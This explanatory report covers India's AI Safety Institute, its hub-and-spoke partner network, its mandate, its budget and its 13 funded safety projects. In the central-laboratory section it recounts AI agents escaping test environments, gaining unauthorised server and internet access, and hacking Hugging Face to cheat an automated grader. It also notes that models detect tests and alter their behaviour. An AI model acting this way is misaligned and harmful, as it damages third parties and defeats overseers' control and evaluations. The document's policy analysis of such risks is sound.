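# India's AI Safety Institute and its hub-and-spoke partnership model

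## What India announced and how the model is meant to work

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests AI systems for risks and advises on what to do about them, usually without power to regulate. The United Kingdom founded the first one in 2023, the year it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. According to Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union then created their own institutes or gave the job to existing bodies. After a second summit in Seoul, the signatory governments agreed to work towards an international network.

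India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. It chose a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small coordinating centre (the hub) hands out work to universities, companies and other organisations (the spokes), which do it with their own people. Britain, by contrast, had built a central laboratory. Much of India's model is still a plan. In October 2026 a senior official still spoke of the institute's formal constitution as a future step.

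### From consultation to announcement

The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a much larger spending programme that the cabinet approved on 7 March 2024 with a five-year budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore (roughly 104 billion rupees). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for the Mission, and IndiaAI, a division of the ministry's Digital India Corporation, runs it day to day. The Mission has seven pillars. Six are for building and spreading AI: computing power, fellowships and training labs, finance for startups, home-grown large models, a platform for public datasets, and applications in fields such as farming and health care. The seventh, Safe and Trusted AI, funds research on responsible AI and includes the institute.

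MeitY began asking outsiders about a safety institute in the autumn of 2024. Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), which the New Delhi non-profit sent on 4 October, responds to the ministry's questions about the institute's core objectives, the organisational structure that would suit them, its strategic partners, its role abroad, and how India could develop its own safety tools. The Foundation asked for a broad governing body with at least a fifth of the places for civil society organisations. It also wanted a safety committee to clear each AI tool before deployment. Neither idea appears in the January announcement or the later call for partners.

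While the institute was still a proposal, Ikigai Law held a roundtable on it with more than 20 people from industry, government, embassies, universities and civil society. They agreed that the institute should have no regulatory powers, and several favoured central coordination combined with a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Ikigai Law advises technology companies, so a consensus against regulation at its event is weak evidence of what the country wanted. However, the official design matched both positions.

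The ministry told Parliament less. Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house, asked whether the government saw the institute as an adviser rather than a regulator, and whether it had decided how to select members. MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the written answer of 20 December, responds to all four parts of his question together. The minister of state, Jitin Prasada, cited India's place in a Stanford ranking, described the Mission's progress pillar by pillar and attached a list of 27 planned data labs. About the institute he wrote only that the government had held a consultation session on its "framework, scope, and operational model", which answered neither of O'Brien's points.

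Six weeks later the institute was official policy. MeitY's press release, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), is mostly about computing power, including long lists of hourly prices for rented AI chips. A short passage covers the institute, which the Mission would "incubate". Research institutions and private companies would join the hub and take up projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The word "incubate" does not specify a legal form. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described a unit inside a spending programme, with no statute of its own.

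The same release lists eight projects that the pillar was already funding, including work at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur on making a trained model forget specific material. Prasada's December answer lists the same eight, so the projects came before the institute. In the January version of hub and spoke, the government publishes themes, organisations propose projects, and the winners carry them out. This looks a lot like an existing grant scheme under a new name. The fuller version came with the call for partners in May.

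### The mandate

On 9 May 2025 IndiaAI published an expression of interest, the Indian government's term for an open call for organisations to propose projects or apply to become partners. IndiaAI later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. The call gives the institute a four-part mandate.

- **Research on tools and benchmarks.** The institute is to drive research on Indian-made tools, measurement systems and benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions that allow a comparison between AI systems) to reduce the risks of AI.
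- **India-specific frameworks.** This covers guidelines, protocols, voluntary commitments and statements of best practice for governing AI.
- **Training.** The institute is to lead training and awareness programmes for "key stakeholders", whom the call does not name.
- **Preparedness for next-generation systems.** IndiaAI gives this one line and no definition.

The first part is the most concrete, and it was still needed in late 2026. That October, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of indigenous benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The fourth part is the vaguest, though it comes closest to the work on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems at the time) that people abroad tend to associate with a safety institute. None of the four parts mentions pre-release testing, which means examining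 a model before the public can use it and depends on the developer's cooperation.

### How work moves from the hub to the partners

An organisation first answers the call with one application, made alone or jointly with others, that names the areas of work it could support. The grant-listing website fundsforNGOs gives seven areas: AI safety research, legal and ethical frameworks, data standards, capacity building, product development, testing and evaluation, and AI metrology (the science of measurement applied to AI systems). Many kinds of organisation are eligible, from public universities to startups.

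The hub selects its partner institutions from the applicants. Each partner then sets up an institute cell, a unit dedicated to the institute's work. IndiaAI describes these cells as the institute's "decentralised capacity". Under this design, the cells do most of the technical work that the hub decides on.

The hub then assigns tasks based on each partner's expertise and the areas that partner offered to cover. fundsforNGOs lists three more criteria: the detailed proposal for each area, the make-up of the proposed cell, and the institute's own work plan. Using the work plan lets the hub start from what it needs done and look for a partner to do it, unlike an ordinary grant round with fixed themes. IndiaAI expects each partner's scope of work to be "dynamic", so that the hub can move a cell to a new problem as the technology changes.

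The most detailed public account of staffing and funding is second-hand. *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*, a news article by Kumar, summarises what IndiaAI expects of applicants. An expert with more than ten years in AI must lead the cell, which needs at least three technical staff, one of whom works at MeitY in New Delhi. The partner must cover at least half of the project's cost from its own resources. It may not spend the institute's money on hardware, and there are limits on overheads and travel.

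Each partner posts one technical staff member to the ministry in New Delhi, so ten partners would give the hub ten people it does not have to recruit. The cost-sharing rule stretches the public budget, but partners must fund half of work whose content the hub can later change. Kumar does not mention whether existing salaries and equipment count towards that half, which could decide whether a university department applies.

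Neither Kumar nor fundsforNGOs mentions how often a cell must report to the hub, or who owns the software, data and findings the cell produces. IndiaAI refers applicants to separate terms and conditions for the grant, where such clauses normally appear. Ownership matters because a startup may want to sell a testing tool that the hub would prefer to give away.

### One task, followed through

Suppose a state health department wants to offer pregnant women a chatbot that answers in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Marathi, and asks the institute whether the chatbot is safe.

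In its network, the hub finds one university cell with researchers who work on Hindi and Tamil, another with Bengali and Marathi speakers, and a startup's cell that builds tools for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. The hub writes a common plan for 500 questions in each language, 2,000 in all, including many where a wrong answer could hurt someone, such as questions about the dose of a medicine or bleeding late in pregnancy. The university cells write the questions the way people type, with English words mixed in and Hindi often in Latin letters, which a test translated from English would miss. The startup's cell puts the questions to the chatbot, and the university cells grade the answers.

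If the graders mark 20 of the 500 Hindi answers as unsafe (4%) and 60 of the 500 Bengali ones (12%), the chatbot may be worse in Bengali, or the Bengali graders may be stricter. The hub checks by giving both teams the same 100 answers in English. If their marks on these agree closely, the chatbot is probably worse in Bengali. If they don't, the hub has to fix the grading rules and run that part again. The hub has to do this check itself, however much other work it delegates, because each cell sees only its own languages.

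Suppose the developer then adds a voice feature halfway through. The scope of work can change, so the hub can move the Hindi and Tamil cell to spoken questions and find someone else to finish its grading. If the exercise costs 10 million rupees (Rs 1 crore), the partners pay at least half and use computers they already own.

The hub cannot enforce the test result. It can advise the health department to hold back the Bengali version, but the department decides. The cells could test the system only because the developer gave them access, since the mandate does not require companies to open their systems to testers before launch.

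### The institute's place in the 2025 Guidelines

The call describes how the institute relates to its partners but contains little about its place in government. MeitY addressed that on 5 November 2025, when it launched the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), drafted by a committee it had set up in July. The committee argues that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime already cover many of the risks. It recommends that each sector's regulator enforce those laws, such as the Reserve Bank of India in finance. This position may not last. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, but on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that it had still not come out.

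The committee proposed two new bodies alongside the institute. A small, permanent AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries, and a Technology & Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The institute would give both bodies risk assessments, updates on industry compliance, and policy recommendations.

The committee lists ten functions for the institute that go well beyond its May 2025 mandate, including drafting standards, forecasting AI's effects on labour and competition, building tools for law enforcement with private partners, and representing India in the international network of institutes. The committee also says explicitly that the institute should test and evaluate AI systems for risks. It recommends "adequate resources" and a dedicated secretariat but doesn't name a sum. It is less definite about structure than the ministry, which had announced in January that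 the institute "will be set up" on a hub-and-spoke model; the committee writes that it "can operate" on one.

Official descriptions disagree on whether the institute exists. In his foreword to the Guidelines, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, writes that the Mission "has instituted" it. A government explainer published three months later, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists the institute among the new bodies that the Guidelines recommend establishing.

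The other two bodies now exist. In April 2026 MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) in place of the proposed AI Governance Group. Its wider economic brief includes studying AI's effects on jobs in advance and sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The minister for electronics and IT chairs it, according to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, although the drafting committee had wanted the government's Principal Scientific Adviser in the chair. The Technology and Policy Expert Committee followed the same month under its original name, with MeitY's secretary as chair.

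The most important change for the institute is in AIGEG's membership. The drafting committee had suggested seats for the telecoms, competition, data protection and financial regulators. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a bulletin from an association of privacy professionals, points out that AIGEG leaves them out. Under the original proposal, a finding about an unsafe banking chatbot would have gone to a group that included the central bank, which can act on it. Now the institute would have to take it to the bank separately. The institute also has no seat among AIGEG's ten members.

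## Partner network or central laboratory: the two cases

The institute has no legal powers and no seat on AIGEG, so its influence will depend on whether regulators and companies trust its tests. Supporters of a partner network think the best people to run those tests already work in universities, startups and civil society groups around India, while supporters of a central laboratory think the hardest tests need a permanent team in one place. Most arguments for the network date from 2024 and early 2025. Most arguments for a central laboratory date from August to October 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of test environments at several large developers.

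### The case for a network

*Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, September 2024) proposed an Indian institute that would be "both a physical location and a series of connections" to groups already working on AI. Chaudhuri, who directed the think tank Carnegie India, suggested basing it at a leading technology university or an incubator for social projects. It would lend laboratory space to people working on farming, water or health, including visitors from Kenya or Germany, and offer them computing power for a fraction of what the IndiaAI Mission spends.

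He gave no estimate and called the essay a set of loose thoughts. The saving is still plausible, because a university already pays for its buildings, professors and much of its equipment. But under the cost-sharing rule, most of that saving goes to the ministry rather than its partners.

Chaudhuri also reported that some people in industry and policy feared "yet another bureaucracy for regulation", a fear he traced to a belief that foreign safety institutes write rules. The fear is partly mistaken, since the British and American institutes don't write binding rules. Still, a set of university teams would probably alarm these people less than a new government directorate.

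A month later Jameela Sahiba, of the New Delhi think tank The Dialogue, argued for hub and spoke on grounds of representation. Her paper *India's AI Safety Institute: Key Considerations for a Critical Initiative* (2024) called the model "particularly effective" for bringing in startups, large companies, universities, civil society and government bodies. She wanted India to concentrate on applications in fields such as health care, finance and logistics. In lending, for example, that means testing the tool that scores loan applications more than the general-purpose model underneath it, and most people who understand loans work in finance.

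Participants at Ikigai Law's roundtable gave similar reasons. They expected a network to respond better to regional problems and to draw in specialists in farming and health care. They also said India was short of data, computing power and skilled people, and proposed using existing regional centres of excellence to make up for the shortage.

The best argument for the network, though, is that outsiders don't know how to look for some harms. Outlook Business' *In India, Caste Not Race Is the Primary Social Reality* reports a talk by Kalika Bali, a principal researcher at Microsoft, at the 2026 AI summit in India. She said that Western AI largely misses caste, the main axis of inequality in India, because its training data come from societies divided along other lines.

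Suppose a bank uses a model to rank loan applications. An American tester might submit the same application under a name common among Black Americans and again under one common among white Americans, then compare the scores. An Indian tester would need pairs of surnames that signal different castes, but the caste a surname signals can vary from state to state. A cell in the region would know which pairs to use. A central team could learn this, but would have to do so again for every state and language.

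Vajiram and Ravi's *Designing India's AI Safety Institute*, written for civil-service exam candidates, summarizes a March 2025 article in The Hindu, a national newspaper. According to the summary, the article presents hub and spoke as a way to reduce the risk of biased AI in a country with many languages, large inequalities and uneven digital literacy. The article's example of a useful partner is Karya, a startup through which rural communities produce data in Indian languages. The example shows that local groups can collect good data, but not whether they can run a rigorous safety test.

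A network may also be harder to shut down. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for overseeing AI and found the British institute fragile because it has no statute behind it and nothing would replace it if it lost political support. A dozen cells with separate employers would not all close at once. Rost also looked at the risk-scoring software that some American courts use in sentencing, where each state decides for itself. No single failure can bring down that whole system, but no national body monitors the tools or collects data on how they perform. India's network would have the same weakness if the hub did little more than hand out projects.

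### The case for a central laboratory

*Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) describes what can go wrong in a test of a frontier model. During a training run at a leading AI company, copies of an unreleased model found that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server. They had internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and staff noticed only when the copies crashed the server.

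The next phase came during an evaluation on nearly 900 security puzzles. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. The purpose was to learn how the automated grader worked so that the agents could cheat it. Hugging Face then had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

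The testers had switched off the safeguards, which Ravindran and Joshi accept as necessary for measuring what a model can do at full strength. This makes the test itself dangerous, so safety has to come from the building and the monitoring. Ten partner cells running such tests would need ten secure facilities, and the partners would have to equip them because the institute's money cannot be spent on hardware. But the company that lost control of its agents was wealthy and had its own secure systems, so a central laboratory would not necessarily be safe.

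Ravindran and Joshi concluded that India still needs experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". Other writers asked for something similar that season. Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, called independent evaluation the piece that India "has invested in least". In Business Standard, Lalitagauri Kulkarni's column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) called for India to build the institutional capacity to judge when a frontier model is safe enough for Indian conditions, and pointed to Britain's strengthening of its own institute. On 1 October, twenty months after the minister had announced an Indian institute, Hindustan Times published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). A caption warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety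 for the developing world.

These are demands for capacity, which do not by themselves make the case for a central laboratory. That case is easiest to make for pre-release testing, where a developer hands over an unreleased model, one of its most valuable secrets. India's call for partners is open to startups and companies, some of which may compete with that developer or sell services to its rivals. One public body with permanent staff and a single set of security rules is easier to trust.

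Permanence also matters for the staff. Members of an institute cell could work on safety full time. But researchers whose posts depend on project money have good reason to look for other jobs before the money runs out, and those who specialize in testing agents for hacking skills would find them quickly.

Another issue is who answers for a mistake. In the Hugging Face case, the developer needed about two months and Hugging Face's own disclosure to fully understand what its agents had done, even though it was investigating its own systems. If a partner cell leaked a model or missed a dangerous ability, the hub would have to reconstruct events inside an organisation it does not run.

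### What Britain's institute can and cannot do

Kulkarni's example, the British institute, is the obvious model for a central body. The British government created it in November 2023 to coordinate research and build an in-house ability to test frontier models. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) reported in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* that it had tested five models by June 2024. Sahiba described it as a startup inside government, with more flexible hiring than an ordinary department. It publishes evaluation results and gives away its model-testing software, Inspect, which Indian researchers can use without permission.

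In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work towards national security. Rost notes that bias and discrimination are outside the institute's scope. This is a serious drawback for India, because an exact copy would leave out caste and language harms, which are much of the reason to have an Indian institute.

The British institute relies on developers to give it access to models voluntarily. It has no legal power to compel a developer to disclose anything, require changes before a launch or block a release. A company can withdraw its cooperation at any time, and no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament when one refuses. A proposed Frontier AI Bill would make evaluation mandatory, but Parliament had not passed it by early 2026. Rost's grades, which are one analyst's judgement, are "failing" for the institute's power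 to correct or stop an AI system and "adequate" for its accountability.

Defenders of the network can therefore reply that India would pay for a laboratory and still depend on the goodwill of foreign companies. That is true, but Britain did get access to unreleased models without any power to demand it. The developers may have agreed because of the institute's technical skill, or because of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj, the companies present committed to independent testing of their latest models. If the summit was the reason, India could build a similar laboratory and still not get access.

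A more basic objection applies to both designs. Sridhar (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*, argued that an institute whose standards companies may ignore amounts to self-regulation, and that companies are not accountable to the public for the standards they choose. She preferred the European Union's AI Office, which can review models, demand information from developers and impose penalties. She added that India had no other regulator enforcing rules on AI at the time, so a purely advisory institute would be the only guide.

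Aneja suggests that the Indian state, one of the country's largest buyers of AI, could use its purchasing to put pressure on developers without a general AI law. It could refuse to buy a system without independent evidence that it works in Indian languages and is safe where officials will use it, and it could require monitoring after launch for high-stakes uses. A developer could still decline the test, but it would lose the contract. This would work with either design, but it suits a network especially well because the evidence buyers need is mostly local.

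### The hybrid proposal

Several participants at the Ikigai Law roundtable favoured a mixed model that would combine the two. The centre would stop ministries from duplicating one another's work, and regional centres, universities and companies would supply local knowledge. Some participants instead discussed a consortium in which universities, companies and government bodies would pool their expertise and resources.

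The roundtable left open how strong the centre should be. Sahiba favoured hub and spoke but wanted the institute "well-funded and staffed with cutting-edge researchers" who would keep track of new harms. Together, the two proposals describe a network with a strong core team.

The United States had already tried a version of this. It placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a long-established standards agency, and gathered more than 280 organisations into a consortium. The agency had its own scientists before the consortium existed, but India would have to build a scientific staff.

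In such a hybrid, the core team could negotiate access to unreleased models, run the dangerous tests and set common grading rules. The cells would write questions in their own languages and test products in their own sectors. In 2024, Digital Empowerment Foundation had suggested a wider approach, with regular schemes through which third parties could test Indian and foreign systems and report what they found. This would open testing to small groups that cannot afford half the cost of a project.

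On paper, India already has the hybrid, since its model includes a hub. The remaining disagreement is about how much the hub can do by itself.

### What carries over to other countries

Some Indian commentators see the institute as an example for other developing countries. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *The door is open* urged the government to set an example for emerging economies, and Chaudhuri had heard the same hope two years earlier. How much of the institute's model those countries could copy depends on what they already have.

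African researchers have considered the problem from a harder starting point. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa. Of 41 African countries in an international index, only 11 showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it difficult for African groups to run the large automated tests that are a core part of many institutes' work.

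The plan for Africa includes an African AI Safety Institute, an early-warning system with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum at the African Union level. It also calls for public education about AI and for policy that puts the rights of the most vulnerable first. It would pool the efforts of many countries, most of which have little AI safety work of their own, while India wants to spread one country's work across many organisations.

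India's network is cheap because the country already has technical universities and companies that can lend staff and pay half the bill. A country with two AI laboratories cannot form much of a network, and a rule that partners must match public money might leave it with no network at all. It could instead give the job of a safety institute to an existing university centre, as Singapore did with the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (Mohanty and Bharadwaj). A regional institute makes more sense for tests that no single country can afford.

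Other countries could probably adopt India's methods for testing AI in different languages more easily than the institute's organisational structure. An Indian procedure for writing test questions and comparing graders across languages could be useful in Nairobi or Accra, though the questions would have to be new.

An international network of safety institutes could help countries share such methods, but India was not a founder. Ten countries and the European Union signed the network's statement of intent in Seoul in May 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India joined only the broader ministerial statement at the same summit. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* name the institute as India's representative in the network, but this does not establish that India is a member.

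India may be able to join the network without a working institute. Kenya had none either, and Segun and colleagues record that its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented it in the network. However, membership may be worth less than it once was. According to Rost, the network has weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing.

### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree first about which risks are urgent. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) see wider adoption and its consequences as India's more immediate concern, since the country is not yet building frontier models. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard in September 2026 that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". He would keep rules for models voluntary but set binding rules where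 companies use AI for hiring, credit, insurance or public services. He would change his position if an Indian laboratory began training at frontier scale or a system in use caused widespread harm.

In the same article, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, asked for an independent regulator that could delay the release of an unsafe frontier model. He calls himself a testing specialist, so he has a professional interest in compulsory tests. Yet he also wants tests to cover regional accents, caste, religion and income, areas in which the network specialises.

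The weak point in the adoption-first view is cybersecurity, because attackers can use a frontier model against a country that has never trained one. Chatterjee (2026), in *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*, reports a warning from India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, that AI could enable cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation. The experts in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) list cyberattacks and deepfakes among the problems for which India needs its own rules. A frontier model's hacking skills are therefore a problem for India too, and caste and language tests will not reveal them.

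Whether a network can test frontier models depends on the kind of test. Any competent cell can buy access to a released model and examine how it answers in Marathi. The case for a central team is stronger for pre-release and dangerous-capability tests, which require secrecy and containment. But even a central team might not get access to the model. Kulkarni recounts that in June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required the company to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access altogether, then restored it within two weeks to more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions. An Indian tester, central or not, could need the US government's consent as well as the developer's.

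Access would not solve every problem either. Rost points out that a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one, and that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Interpreting a test that finds no dangerous ability takes experienced people, which is a reason to keep at least some of them together.

The hub can be a small office if its job is to match tasks with partners. But the *India AI Governance Guidelines* make the institute responsible for "technical validation", and somebody has to check whether the partners' tests measure what they are supposed to measure. Tests often don't. Aneja cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that only 16% used rigorous methods to compare models and about half were meant to measure qualities such as "reasoning" but did not define them.

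Neither Ikigai Law nor Sahiba estimates how many staff a hub would need. In the current design, each partner would lend the hub one person. Ten people from ten partners might be enough to check grading rules and compare results across languages. But they would still have ten different employers, and they would be a small team for running dangerous tests on a frontier model alongside that work.

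## What the institute has delivered by December 2026

By autumn 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had 13 safety projects in place, but the institute that should coordinate such work had still not been formally constituted. There is therefore little evidence on how well a hub-and-spoke network performs, but more on whether India has the people and money that either design would need.

### Whether the institute exists

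The ministry has given Parliament different accounts of whether the institute has been launched. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (March 2026) reprints many of them in the ministry's written answers, which are mostly undated. In one answer, the ministry lists "Launched AI Safety Institute" among the Mission's first-year achievements. In another, it says the institute "is being established". In a third, it says both that Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the launch at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and that the institute "will be set up" on a hub-and-spoke model.

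In its answer about the partners, the ministry wrote that it had issued the call for partnerships and that the proposals were "currently under evaluation". The answer must date from between June and early October 2025. In it, the ministry cites a June 2025 paper from the securities regulator and describes the second round of safety projects as undecided, and it announced the winners of that round on 7 October 2025.

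Later official texts, such as the secretary's foreword to the Guidelines and the explainer from the Press Information Bureau, conflict too. *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), the March review of the ministry's budget by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, reproduces a list of the Mission's targets that includes "Establishing the AI Safety Institute". This is weak evidence that the work of establishing it was unfinished, because the list also includes 10,000 AI chips, a number the Mission had already passed by the ministry's count.

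The clearest statement came on 7 October 2026 from Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer and a joint secretary at MeitY. Business Standard reported that he expected the number of projects to grow once the institute was formally constituted. This is the newspaper's paraphrase, but Shrivastava helps run the programme and has no obvious reason to understate its progress. All these statements are consistent if the government launched the institute as a programme, with a name, a mandate and a call for partners, but has not yet made it an organisation.

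This matters most for access to unreleased models. IndiaAI could sign an agreement with a developer on the institute's behalf, but the developer would want to know who will be responsible for its model in three years.

The committee also asked whether anyone in India periodically audits AI models for accuracy. The ministry cited the Mission's projects, the national auditor's framework for checking AI in the public sector, and the securities regulator's paper. It did not mention the institute or name a completed audit in that part of its answer.

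There is only weak evidence that the network design caused the delay. Supporters of a central laboratory could point out that the ministry has to choose and contract with many partners before work can start, but a central laboratory would have needed a building and permanent staff, and might have taken just as long. MeitY created AIGEG and its expert committee within six months of the proposal, but this shows only that it can quickly set up bodies that need no laboratory or partners.

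### The money

The pillar that houses the institute has the smallest budget in the Mission. In the ministry's five-year breakdown, Safe and Trusted AI receives Rs 20.46 crore (about 205 million rupees) of the Rs 10,371.92 crore total, or 0.2%. Computing receives Rs 4,563.36 crore, 223 times as much, and overheads and contingencies receive five times as much. One startup, Gnani.ai, asked the Mission for Rs 60 crore in funding and Rs 50 crore in computing to build a voice model.

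The pillar's budget averages about Rs 4.1 crore a year. If all of it went to the 13 projects, they would receive an average of Rs 1.57 crore each over the five years, leaving nothing for the institute.

If all of it went instead to ten institute cells, each would get about 4.1 million rupees a year, or 8.2 million if a partner matched it. That would have to cover the cell's leader, technical staff, travel and overheads. The real figure would be lower because part of the money goes to the projects.

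However, this is the pillar's budget and not the institute's. The breakdown adds up to the sum that the cabinet approved in March 2024, almost eleven months before the minister announced the institute, and it has no separate line for one. The ministry could add money from elsewhere in the Mission, which has been spending far less than planned:

| Financial year (April to March) | Ministry's request | First allocation | Revised allocation | Spent |
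|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | Rs 551.75 crore | Rs 551.75 crore | Rs 173 crore | Rs 19.24 crore |
| 2025-26 | Rs 2,000 crore | Rs 2,000 crore | Rs 800 crore | Rs 256.86 crore by 31 December |
| 2026-27 | Rs 2,000 crore | Rs 1,000 crore | – | – |

By the end of 2025 the Mission had spent about 2.7% of its five-year budget. The ministry said it had used the early period to set up institutions, consult stakeholders and write operational guidelines, and that work had since sped up. The committee asked for the reasons for the low spending and, according to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026), also saw a need for more realistic budgets. The committee's recommendation on the Mission covers chips, electricity, water and an Indian-built model, but does not mention the safety institute.

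The Mission's halved allocation for 2026-27 probably isn't holding the institute back. At Rs 1,000 crore, it is still almost four times what the Mission spent in the first nine months of the previous year. The safety pillar's entire five-year budget equals only 2% of that allocation.

The budget is strong evidence that India was not planning a central laboratory in 2024, but it doesn't show that a network is the better choice. It also counts against the hybrid that several people at Ikigai Law's roundtable favoured, because the pillar could hardly pay the salaries of a strong core team. A network can start on this budget if its partners actually pay their half.

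### The 13 projects

The 13 projects came from two open calls. The Mission chose eight from more than 2,000 responses to the first. The second drew more than 400 proposals and produced five winners, according to MeitY's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). The second call opened on 10 December 2024, so both calls came before the institute, and none of the projects began as a task that a hub assigned to a partner.

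In the table, IIIT stands for a group of information technology institutes separate from the IITs.

| Subject | Project | Who runs it | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | Synthetic data to reduce bias in datasets | IIT Roorkee | First |
| Bias and fairness | Reducing bias in medical AI, including image analysis and diagnosis | National Institute of Technology Raipur | First |
| Bias and fairness | A three-step fairness certificate for AI systems | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Center | First |
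| Bias and fairness | Gender bias in language models for farming | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Second |
| Deepfakes | Saakshya, a detection system made of several AI agents | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Second |
| Deepfakes | AI Vishleshak, for fake audio and video and forged signatures | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's forensic service | Second |
| Deepfakes | Real-time detection of cloned voices | IIT Kharagpur | Second |
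| Privacy | Training models across separate datasets while resisting attacks | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Center | First |
| Privacy | Explainable, privacy-preserving analysis of behaviour in crowds | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | First |
| Auditing | ParakhAI, a toolkit that involves citizens in audits | Civic Data Labs | First |
| Auditing | Track-LLM, for gaps in existing tests of language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Center | First |
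| Unlearning | Making generative models forget specific material | IIT Jodhpur | First |
| Security testing | Anvil, for attacking generative AI to find its weaknesses | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Second |

The IIT Roorkee project tackles a common cause of bias, skewed training data. Suppose a bank trains a model on 1,000 old loan decisions. It approved 480 of the 800 men who applied (60%) and 40 of the 200 women (20%), so the model may learn to rate women lower.

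One remedy is to create artificial records until all four groups are the same size. With 480 in each, the approval rate in the training data is 50% for both sexes. However, 440 of the 480 approved women are artificial, all derived from the 40 real ones. If most of those 40 happened to be teachers, the model may learn to favour teachers.

The remedy also requires data on who belongs to which group. A bank that never recorded caste cannot balance its data by caste, and surnames are an unreliable substitute because many Indians use initials to hide theirs.

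The committee had asked about progress on the unlearning, synthetic data, medical bias and auditing projects, four of the eight from the first call. The ministry replied with a table of titles and organisations and reported only one result, that the Roorkee team had developed an initial method for balancing datasets by outcome and by sensitive attributes such as sex.

Balancing the data is an early step that happens before a model is trained. When MeitY described the project in January 2025, its aim was to handle bias during training.

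The farming project comes closest of the 13 to the local testing that supporters of a network want. Digital Futures Lab and Karya plan to produce a benchmark that others can use freely. One way to build it would be to ask a model the same question as a man and as a woman. In Hindi this takes only a small change, because the verb in a sentence such as "I grow wheat" ends differently for male and female speakers.

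Suppose the testers ask 200 questions about buying a water pump, and the model suggests a bank loan in 90 answers to men and 60 answers to women. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the testers would have to ask each version of a question several times to learn how much of the gap is due to chance. This project should show whether Karya can help run a rigorous test as well as collect data.

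The 13 projects give moderate support to one part of the case for a network, because they show that India has groups that want this work and can win funding for it. Nineteen organisations take part, from Himachal Pradesh in the north to Madras in the south, and eight of the projects are joint. It is much less certain that these groups can do the work well, because the ministry's answer to the committee contains only one early result.

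The list also supports the other side's main complaint, since none of the 13 descriptions mentions pre-release testing or the dangerous abilities of frontier models. Anvil and Track-LLM deal with language models only in general. Yet when Shrivastava argued for guardrails in October 2026, he cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The Mission chose its projects before either event, so timing partly explains the gap. Still, the gap is fairly strong evidence that open calls for proposals do not produce this kind of testing by themselves.

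### Whether India has a safety benchmark

At the same event, Mayank Vatsa of IIT Jodhpur said that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". His institute runs two of the 13 projects, so he is well placed to know the field. But his claim covers every university and company in India, so one counterexample would refute it.

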